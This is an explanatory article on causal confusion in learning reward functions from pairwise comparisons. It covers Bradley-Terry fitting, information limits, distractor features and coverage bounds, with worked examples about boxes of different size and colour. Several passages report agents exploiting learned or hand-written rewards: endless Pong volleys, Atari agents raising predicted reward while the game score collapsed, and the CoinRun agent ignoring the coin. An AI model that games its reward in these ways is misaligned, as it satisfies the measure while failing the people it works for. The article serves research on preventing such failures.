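# Causal confusion in reward learning from pairwise comparisons

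## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Causal confusion in reward learning is a failure in which a model of what people prefer relies on features that accompanied the preferred behaviour but did not cause the preference. It arises in preference-based reward learning, a family of methods for training AI systems on tasks whose goal is hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer supplies the reward function, the rule that turns each situation and action into a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write that rule. But people can watch two attempts and tell which they like better, and preference-based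 methods fit a reward function to such judgements.

### From recorded behaviour to a trained policy

The procedure has four steps.

1. An agent acts in its environment and the experimenter records what it does. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from such a record, or a segment of one.
2. A person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The resulting label, a pairwise comparison, records which of the two the person preferred and nothing else.
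3. A supervised learning algorithm fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to the comparisons. The function that comes out is the learned reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, until the agent collects as much learned reward as possible.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, hired raters compared video clips of trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on an average pair. They could also declare a tie or mark the clips as impossible to compare, in which case the pair was left out of the data. About 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks; for Atari games the team used 5,500. Collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy all happened at the same time, so raters kept seeing clips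 of what the agent had most recently learned to do. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) instead worked offline, gathering all comparisons first, fitting the reward model once, and then optimising a policy against it for a million steps. Chatbot developers use the same procedure under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their raters compare pairs of conversations, and the policy is the language model, as described in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

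When people label the comparisons, the reward function behind their judgements is unknown, and it is debatable whether a single function could represent those judgements. To measure the quality of a learned reward, researchers therefore often replace the human rater with a program that compares pairs of trajectories using a reward function they chose. This function, the true reward, determines the preferences, but the learner sees only the labels. In Atari experiments, the true reward is usually the game's score.

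Comparison feedback can be sparse in two ways. There may be few labels, because human time is expensive. Each label also contains little information, and more rating hours would add labels without changing that.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward function to choices requires an assumption about how reward and choice hang together. Nearly everyone in this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

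$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

where $r(A)$ is the reward summed over all steps of A. Suppose A earns 5 in total and B earns 3. The gap is 2, $\exp(-2)$ is about 0.135, and the probability comes to 1/1.135, or about 0.88. Totals of 105 and 103 give the same 0.88, since only the gap enters. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

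If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance to a target, the reward gap between two options depends only on the feature difference, which is one option's features minus the other's. A feature that has the same value in both options cancels out.

Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable. With A standing for the preferred member of each pair, the quantity to maximise is the likelihood

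$$L(\theta) = \prod_{(A,B)} \frac{\exp(r_\theta(A))}{\exp(r_\theta(A)) + \exp(r_\theta(B))}$$

Programs minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, called the cross-entropy loss. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model gives the preferred trajectory a total reward 2 higher than the other's, and 2.13 if it gives it a total 2 lower. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so any reward function that gives the preferred trajectories higher totals lowers the loss, whatever inputs it uses.

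The model also assumes that raters often err when two options are nearly equal and almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy pairs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write this correction as $0.9P + 0.05$, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Label noise, meaning labels that disagree with the true reward, is harmless under these assumptions only if it is random. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the same formula in *B-Pref* and point out that it does not model a rater's systematic biases, which can lead to poor inferences about the preferences.

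### The box that is both large and red

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give a picture of what can go wrong. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for storing toys. Every training pair shows the arm with a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the rater always prefers the large red one. Size is a causal feature here, a property of behaviour that the true reward depends on. Colour is a distractor feature, an input that the true reward does not depend on. (An input counts as a distractor whether or not it correlates with the labels; this one happens to correlate perfectly.)

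Suppose the learned reward is a weight for "large" plus a weight for "red". On every training pair, the reward gap between the two boxes equals the sum of the weights. A model with weights 2 and 0 uses only size, and a model with weights 0 and 2 uses only colour, but both assign probability 0.88 to the rater's choice, so their losses are identical. Held-out pairs from the same source can't distinguish the models, because the large box is red in those pairs too. If a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the size model still gives the large box a probability of 0.88, while the colour model gives it 0.12.

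A test set that reverses a correlation from training in this way is called a swapped test. Hwang and colleagues later run one with boxes. A swapped test deliberately creates distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given afterwards. The training set lacked coverage because the compared pairs contained only two of the four combinations of size and colour.

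Tien and colleagues mention two possible sources of such correlations: a common cause behind the two features, or a bias in how the experimenter collected the trajectories. When there are few labels, the correlation can also arise by chance. If a feature is unrelated to the preferences and favors either trajectory with equal probability, it has about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing with ten labels in a row. A model with a thousand such inputs will therefore have, on average, about one that agrees with all ten labels.

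Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on features that accompany the outcome in the training data but do not cause it. The colour model has this problem, but no score computed on red-and-large pairs would reveal it.

### Three checks for reward misidentification

A confused reward model does damage only when a policy optimised against it goes wrong. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but an agent that optimises it behaves poorly according to the true reward. This typically happens because the model is confused about a distractor. It can also happen when the model relates the causal features to the reward in a way that happens to hold only in the training data, for example by using the signed offset between a spoon and a mouth when the reward depends on the distance. Tien and colleagues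 run three checks to distinguish reward misidentification from more ordinary failures.

The learned reward must first predict preferences accurately on trajectories that it did not see in training. This rules out the usual failures of supervised learning (too little data, too small a network, overfitting), but only on data similar to the training data. The colour model would predict preferences on such data with perfect accuracy.

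The policy optimised against the learned reward must also score badly on the true reward. This excludes reward errors that don't harm the policy, which are fairly common. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model whose loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum because it could not distinguish clips with nearly equal scores. But the model had learned the events that matter, such as crashes, and the agent trained on it drove well.

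The last check tests whether a bad policy is due to the learned reward or to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which sometimes fails to find high-reward behaviour even when the reward function is perfect. It uses the learned reward to score two policies, the bad one that was optimised against it and a good one trained directly on the true reward. If the algorithm merely searched badly, the good policy should score higher. If the bad policy scores higher, the algorithm succeeded in optimising the learned reward, and the error lies in that reward. In the robot simulations of Tien and colleagues, the bad policies scored higher.

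These checks require a known true reward and a good policy for comparison, so they are suited to controlled experiments. Casper and colleagues note that when the labels come from people, developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. The evaluation then depends on the same human approval as the training, so both can fail together.

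### Where the idea came from

The term causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions without a reward function. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first network's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, and the second's is the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

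Their experiments reproduced the pattern by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. Policies trained with and without this input all predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with it needed far more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, they had lower validation loss but scored worse. The paper also cites driving results by other researchers. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but it covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had about twice as many collisions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom in the same terms, as low loss on recorded data and poor performance once the policy acts.

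Reward learning makes distribution shift worse in one respect. While an imitator drifts away from the expert's situations through small errors, an agent that optimises a learned reward moves towards situations that the reward model scores too highly, and these tend to lie outside the model's training data.

Reports of such behaviour predate the term. Christiano and colleagues tried training their reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endlessly repeating volleys. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The exploitation persisted only with frozen models, because raters who kept labelling new clips could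 mark down the bad behaviour as it appeared. These cases are weak evidence for causal confusion because neither team traced the failure to a distractor feature. Ibarz and colleagues suspected that the failure was partly due to the model placing rewards at slightly wrong moments, which the agents exploited.

### Two neighbouring failures

Agents also exploit reward functions that people write by hand. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when they include learned rewards. The mistake in a hand-written function is in the specification, and a programmer can in principle find it by reading the code. A model can learn a misidentified reward even when every label is correct, because it generalises wrongly from the labels.

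In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the feedback was correct throughout training. The correlation between coin and wall misleads the policy in the same way that the correlation between size and colour misleads a learned reward function.

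Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training shows whether the fault lies in the reward or in the policy. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin receives no reward, whereas a misidentified reward function scores the failing policy highly. A better reward model therefore could not have helped the CoinRun agent, but more varied training levels did. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the levels.

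## How much one comparison says about the reward

A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit of information about the reward, and usually less. It gives a full bit only if the reward functions that the learner considers possible split into two equally probable halves that predict opposite choices, and the rater chooses without error. Hwang and colleagues name this limit as one reason why preference-based learning is prone to causal confusion, since so little information leaves many explanations of a choice indistinguishable. More answer options raise the limit only slightly, for example to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, when raters can also answer "tie".

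### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a learner expects the rater to prefer trajectory A with probability $p$, the entropy of the coming label is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A label can carry no more information about the reward than its entropy, which is 1 bit when the learner gives one answer probability $p = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, and 0 when the learner is certain. At $p = 0.9$, the learner gets the answer it expects nine times out of ten, and that answer barely changes its beliefs about the reward.

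Entropy is only an upper limit, because part of the uncertainty about a label may come from the rater's errors. Mutual information leaves that part out. For reward parameters $\theta$ and a label $Y$, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the formula

$$I(\theta; Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[H(Y \mid \theta)]$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and the expectation is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward. The difference equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward, and *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) explains the quantity this way.

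Suppose both answers are equally likely to be preferred, but chance flips 10 per cent of the labels. The label's entropy is 1 bit. The random flips account for 0.47 bits of this, so the label carries at most 0.53 bits about the reward. It carries less if the learner can already partly predict the rater's preference. If the learner can predict the real preference with 90 per cent confidence and the error rate is the same, it predicts the recorded label correctly 82 per cent of the time. The label's entropy is then 0.68 bits, and subtracting the 0.47 bits of error leaves 0.21 bits.

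A label can also be uncertain and carry no information about which reward model is right. When the rater again compares the large red box with the small blue one, the size model and the colour model both assign a probability of 0.88 to the choice of the large red box. The label has an entropy of 0.53 bits, all of it from rater error. A learner who starts with even odds on the two models keeps even odds whichever box the rater picks, so the mutual information between the label and the correct model is zero. For a large blue box and a small red one, the models predict opposite choices, and the label gives the same learner 0.47 bits about which model is right.

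### Differences that the rater overlooks

Raters may also fail to notice a difference they would care about. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by replacing the reward gap $\Delta$ in the logistic function with $\eta + \beta\Delta$. The multiplier $\beta$ represents the attention the rater gives to the relevant difference, and $\eta$ represents a habit unrelated to it, such as favouring the option shown first. If both are zero, the label is a fair coin flip, which has one bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward.

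An even split of votes can mean that the options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to check, as when the other is a fluent answer with a subtle error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split always implies a small reward gap. Xing proves that no statistical method can separate the effects of reward, attention and habit using choices alone without further assumptions, because many combinations of the three give the same choice probabilities.

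Finding the better option in a pair takes more labels when attention is low. Xing derives a minimum number of independent labels on one pair that any method needs to do this, and it grows with the inverse square of attention. For a gap of 0.2 and an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the minimum is about 64 labels at $\beta = 1$ and about 256 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Xing also measured the information in real choices, using an existing perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 decisions about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other, was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap; people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close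 and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The most sensitive participant's choices followed the gap six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. These figures don't carry over to preference data, because judging angles is different from judging behaviour. But choices carry almost no information about size because the question asks only which option is better.

### One direction per label

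Mutual information condenses what a label reveals into one number. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Fisher information shows which weights the label helps to determine. It measures how strongly the probability of the observed choices responds to small changes in the weights, and with many labels its inverse approximates the variance of the estimated weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the feature difference $d$. One comparison contributes

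$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\, d\, d^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the choice and $d\,d^{\top}$, the outer product of the feature difference with itself, is a table of the products of all its entries.

For the large red box against the small blue one, with features "large" and "red", the difference is $d = (1, 1)$. At $p = 0.88$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.105, so

$$\mathcal{I} = 0.105 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

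If the two weights rise together, the predicted probability changes, so the label provides evidence about the change. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the prediction stays the same and the label provides no information. The comparison therefore constrains the sum of the weights but not how that sum is divided between size and colour. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one gives the difference $(1, -1)$, which constrains the size weight minus the colour weight. Each label provides information about the weights only along the direction of its feature difference. Determining $k$ weights requires at least $k$ comparisons with linearly independent differences, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others.

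The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to choose either option. At a reward gap of 4 it is 0.018, about a fourteenth of the peak. Shen and colleagues compare such lopsided pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. In particular, easy pairs hardly constrain the size of the weights. Suppose one hypothesis gives a certain kind of pair a gap of 4, and another doubles all the weights, making the gap 8. The expected choice then has probability 0.982 under the first and 0.9997 under the second. If the rater makes that choice on 100 such pairs in a row, the odds of the doubled weights relative to the original ones rise only about sixfold.

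The most evenly matched pair is not necessarily the most informative. Two identical trajectories give $p = 0.5$, but their feature difference is zero, and so is the Fisher information. With a single feature and a fixed weight, a larger feature difference $d$ raises $d\,d^{\top}$ but lowers $p(1-p)$. Their product, the Fisher information, peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the rater picks the better option 92 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons that combine large and varied feature differences with moderate reward gaps.

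### A thousand irrelevant features

The risk that an irrelevant feature matches every label by chance falls quickly as labels are added. Take 10 correct labels and 1,000 unrelated binary features. Assume that every feature differs between the two trajectories of every pair, and that it favours the preferred trajectory with probability one half, independently of the other features and the other pairs. A given feature then matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024. A feature that points the wrong way every time fits just as well, because the model can give it a negative weight, so the probability that a feature or its opposite fits is 1/512. For at least one of the thousand, the probability is

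$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{512}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

With 20 labels the chance per feature drops to 1/524,288, and the probability of any match to about 0.2 per cent.

Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. A thousand features and their opposites make 2,000 candidate explanations. Singling out one takes $\log_2 2000$, or about 11 bits, but ten labels carry at most ten. Each doubling of the number of features requires about one more label, so a model with a million features has roughly the same 85 per cent risk after 20 labels as a model with a thousand has after 10.

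A model credits a preference to noise in this way because training does not favour the causal feature over features that match the labels by chance. On average, about two of the thousand features match all ten labels. If the causal feature is also among the inputs and the model gives all three equal weight, it ranks every training pair correctly. On new pairs, it errs whenever both chance features favour the worse trajectory, which happens a quarter of the time. Testing on new pairs therefore reveals this kind of confusion, and adding enough of them to the training set removes it, whereas some correlations persist however much data the experimenter collects. The calculation also assumes that all ten labels are correct.

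The calculation assumes that features are independent of one another, which is unrealistic for the pixels of an image, for example. If many features are near copies, the expected number of matches is still about two, but the matches come in clusters, and the probability of at least one falls below 86 per cent. But the calculation also considers only single features. Even when no single feature matches, a linear model with at least as many features as labels can fit any set of labels exactly if the vectors of feature differences are linearly independent.

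Dependence between the pairs makes chance matches more likely. An experimenter can get ten labels by comparing all pairs among only five trajectories. An irrelevant numerical feature then matches all ten labels if it puts the five in the right order or in exactly the reverse order. Each has probability 1/120, for a total of 1/60, so about 17 out of a thousand such features will match.

### Labels that repeat one another

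The ten labels on five trajectories carry less than ten bits because the information in them overlaps. If a rater who makes no errors prefers A to B and B to C, comparing A with C adds no information. If there are no ties, the ordering of the trajectories determines every label. $N$ trajectories have $N!$ possible orderings, so the full set of error-free labels on all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs carries at most $\log_2(N!)$ bits, which is 6.9 bits for five trajectories.

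The gap between labels and bits widens as the set grows. The figures in this table are calculated directly from the formula and are not a published result.

| Trajectories | Labels on all pairs | Maximum information | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 bits | 0.69 |
| 40 | 780 | 159 bits | 0.20 |
| 324 | 52,326 | 2,240 bits | 0.04 |

The last row uses the size of a training set in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments. Going from 40 to 324 trajectories multiplies the number of labels by 67 and the maximum information by 14. An experimenter could instead get up to 780 bits from 780 labels by comparing pairs that share no trajectories, which takes 1,560 trajectories.

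All-pairs designs suit experiments with simulated raters, since a program can easily compare every pair. The number of labels in these experiments is a poor guide to how many human judgements would be needed for the same result. When a rater makes errors, repeated and overlapping comparisons help to average them out, and the frequency of errors on a pair gives information about the reward gap. The labels can then carry more than $\log_2(N!)$ bits in total, although each one carries less than it would without errors.

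### Margin and connectivity

How the compared pairs are chosen therefore matters as much as their number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) expresses this through two quantities, margin and connectivity. The paper starts with the case of unlimited data. If some reward function in the model class can represent the preference probabilities, Bradley-Terry training then recovers them for the pairs that occur in the data. The result doesn't guarantee this for other pairs.

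The margin of a pair is the difference in true reward between its two options. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin.

Connectivity measures whether agreement on the compared pairs forces agreement elsewhere. For any two reward functions $f$ and $g$ in the model class, write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the gaps they assign to a pair. The connectivity degree is

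$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}\left[f - g\right]}$$

The numerator is the average squared disagreement about the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of $f - g$ over the options on which the model will be tested, averaged over contexts. The infimum picks out the worst case, the two functions that differ least in training relative to how much they differ at test time. For the boxes, the worst case is the size model and the colour model, which agree on every training pair but not on large blue boxes, so $\lambda$ is zero. For a linear reward with centred features, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product $d\,d^{\top}$, scaled by the spread of the features in the test data. $\lambda$ measures coverage, and it falls to zero if the compared pairs leave out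 a direction that the test data contain.

The paper's error bound states that, with high probability, the average squared error in the learned gaps is at most a constant times $C/\lambda$. The term $C$ combines a part that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels and a measure of how well the model class can fit random labels, the ability that makes chance matches possible. The accuracy bound builds on it:

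$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\left(|\Delta^*| \geq k\right) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true gap of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. If 90 per cent of test pairs have a gap of at least 1 and the subtracted term is 0.05 at $k = 1$, the model orders at least 85 per cent of the pairs correctly. Halving the connectivity would lower the guarantee at this $k$ to 80 per cent. At zero connectivity the bound gives no guarantee, however many labels there are.

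Both bounds assume that the model class contains the true reward, that rewards stay within a fixed range and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Because the constants are unspecified, a practitioner can't use the bounds to calculate how many labels to collect.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the predictions on synthetic data with 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers. A small neural network defined the true reward as a similarity between items, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a network of the same design learned it from comparisons. To vary the margin, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. With few comparisons, this change raised accuracy substantially, especially on the pairs whose scores had been closest. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

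To vary connectivity, they kept the reward the same and changed how they drew the rejected item in each comparison. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when almost all the rejected items were very bad or almost all were very good. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. A poorly connected dataset fails to separate some pair of reward functions, but the true reward function may not be in that pair. In a final test, they chose the rejected items to maximise connectivity. This helped when the reward gaps were large, but not when they were too small for the labels to be reliable.

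The finding that large margins help seems to contradict the Fisher information, which is lowest for easy pairs. The next table separates the two effects. Its third column is for a learner that knows the size of the gap but considers either option equally likely to be the better one.

| Reward gap | Probability that the rater picks the better option | Bits about which option is better | $p(1-p)$ |
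|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.018 |

As the gap widens, the label indicates more reliably which option is better but becomes less sensitive to the exact size of the gap. Accuracy, as Pukdee and colleagues define it, depends only on the order. The margin in their accuracy bound also applies to the test pairs, where a wide gap leaves room for error, whereas the Fisher information concerns the training pairs.

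Their error bound also becomes looser when some pairs can be very easy, because its constant grows as the smallest possible value of $p(1-p)$ shrinks. That value depends on the range of the rewards. Doubling rewards that ran from −1 to 1 would allow squared errors four times as large without reversing an order, but it would also cut the smallest $p(1-p)$ by a factor of about six. The evenly spaced scores in the experiment avoided this reduction because they widened the smallest gaps without extending the range.

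For causal confusion, the exact reward gap between two trajectories matters more than their order. Suppose a causal feature separates every training pair by a reward of 4, and the model wrongly gives a distractor feature a weight of 1. The model then predicts the preferred trajectory with probability 0.95 or 0.99, where the true value is 0.98. It still orders every training pair correctly, so the labels provide little evidence against the distractor. When two trajectories differ only in the distractor, the rater is indifferent, but the model predicts that one will be preferred with probability 0.73.

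## Why more labels do not separate features that vary together

Enough additional labels would correct the distractor's weight in that example, because the distractor sometimes favours the worse trajectory. A few hundred labels would show that neither 0.95 nor 0.99 matches the rater's actual 0.98. Chance correlations also shrink, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent pairs, from about 0.32 at ten pairs to 0.03 at a thousand.

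More labelled pairs do not weaken a correlation that comes from how the experimenter produced the pairs. If the robot handles only large red boxes and small blue ones, size and colour correlate perfectly however many pairs the dataset contains.

### One equation for two weights

Suppose one box exceeds the other by 1 unit of size and 3 units of colour in every training pair. The true reward gives size a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0. A learned reward with weights $w_s$ for size and $w_c$ for colour has a gap of $w_s + 3w_c$ on every pair, and the likelihood depends on the weights only through this sum. The rater picks the larger box 88 per cent of the time, so unlimited labels would establish that the sum is 2. They would not distinguish between the weights (2, 0), (0, 0.67) and (−1, 1), which all give that sum.

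The training algorithm still has to return one pair of weights. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the larger box. If the rater picks that box, the step is proportional to $(1-p)\cdot(1, 3)$, and if the rater picks the smaller one, to $-p\cdot(1, 3)$. Every step is therefore a multiple of (1, 3), so weights that start at zero stay proportional to (1, 3) and end at (0.2, 0.6), where $0.2 + 3(0.6) = 2$.

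A swapped pair compares a large blue box with a small red one, with the difference (1, −3). The learned gap is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, so the model gives the large box a 0.17 probability of being preferred, while the true probability is 0.88. More labels only bring the estimate closer to −1.6. If the rater never errs, the result is worse. Training keeps widening the gap on the training pairs, and the swapped gap stays at −0.8 times that value, so the model becomes increasingly confident in the wrong box.

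The model follows colour on the swapped pair because colour's larger variation counts twice. The colour weight grows three times as fast as the size weight during training, and the model then multiplies it by a difference three times as large. Colour therefore contributes 1.8 of the gap of 2, and size contributes 0.2. Rescaling colour so that it also differed by 1 would make the weights equal and the swapped pair a tie. If size differed by 3 and colour by 1, the model would choose correctly. The outcome depends on the units of the inputs, and the labels contain no information about those units.

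Penalising large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, doesn't help. Of all the weights that produce the required gap, those proportional to (1, 3) have the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty also pushes training towards them. The starting point does matter, because training never changes the part of the weights that lies along (3, −1), the direction at right angles to (1, 3). A run that starts at (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.1, 0.3) and gets the swapped pair right only because of where it started.

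These calculations hold exactly for a linear reward. A neural network forms its own features during training, so it is hard to know in advance how much they will vary relative to one another. But if two inputs are perfectly correlated, it is still impossible to tell from the comparisons which one the preferences depend on. In one of Hwang and colleagues' coloured-cube tasks, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 raised a network's accuracy on colour-swapped pairs only from 0.57 to 0.69.

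### When the correlation is imperfect

If size and colour sometimes vary separately, the labels do determine both weights in the end, but the number of labels needed can be very large. Scale both features so that their differences have a mean square of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between the differences. The Fisher information from $n$ labels is then

$$n\,p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

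Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with many labels the variance of the estimated weights approaches the inverse of this matrix. For each weight, inverting it gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{w}) \approx \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} \cdot \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

Statisticians call the second factor variance inflation. The third column of the table shows its effect on the number of labels needed to bring the standard error of a weight down to 0.1 when raters are nearly indifferent. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the two features point in opposite directions, for features that can only point one way or the other in each pair.

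| Correlation $r$ | Variance inflation | Labels needed | Pairs where the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 533 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2,105 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20,100 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 200,100 | 0.05% |

The formula assumes a linear reward with two features, independent pairs, many labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and reward gaps small enough that $p(1-p)$ is about the same for every pair. With more than two features, $r^2$ becomes the share of one feature's variation that all the others together predict. This share can be high even if no two features correlate strongly. For example, a feature that is the sum of ten independent ones correlates with each of them at only 0.32, yet together they predict it perfectly. The correlation that matters is between feature differences within pairs, so two features that correlate across trajectories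 can still vary separately in the comparisons if the experimenter chooses the pairs well.

Testing on held-out pairs from the same source does not show how large the errors in the individual weights are. On these pairs, the expected squared error in the predicted gap is $2/(n\,p(1-p))$ at every correlation $r$ below 1, because an overestimate of one weight comes with an underestimate of the other and the errors mostly cancel. If the correlation reverses, the errors add up, and the expected squared error is larger by a factor of $(1+r^2)/(1-r^2)$, which is 9.5 at $r = 0.9$ and about 100 at $r = 0.99$.

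### A bound on the error where there is coverage

Zhu and colleagues also derive a guarantee for any number of labels. If the reward is linear with $k$ weights and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \leq C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the vector of learned weights, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $d_i$ is the feature difference of pair $i$, and $C$ is a constant that grows with the range of the rewards. The subscript $\Sigma$ means the covariance of the feature differences weights the error. For an error vector $e$, the left side is $\sqrt{e^{\top}\Sigma e}$, the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps on the compared pairs.

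In the example with boxes, the learned weights differ from the true weights by $e = (-1.8, 0.6)$. On a training pair, these errors contribute −1.8 and +1.8 to the gap, so the weighted error is zero and the bound holds. On the swapped pair, they add up to −3.6, which changes the gap from its true value of 2 to a learned value of −1.6. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy only in directions that the compared pairs cover.

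A policy can go wrong for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of labels above one. They compare it with a pessimistic method, which collects all the weights that are plausible given the data, scores each policy by the worst of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score. In the four-action problem, its shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general it is at most

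$$C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \cdot \left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\bar{\phi}^* - v\right)\right\|$$

where $\bar{\phi}^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's choices and $v$ is a reference vector that the experimenter may choose freely. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a small addition to its diagonal gives it one.) The second factor measures coverage. It is large if the best policy differs from the reference in a direction that the comparisons rarely varied.

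The reference vector $v$ is included because choosing a policy requires only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparisons contain no information about the first weight, and with $v = 0$ the coverage factor can grow without limit. But the first feature has the same value for both actions, so its weight does not affect the choice between them. Setting $v = (1, 0)$ removes this shared feature and keeps the factor at 1 or below.

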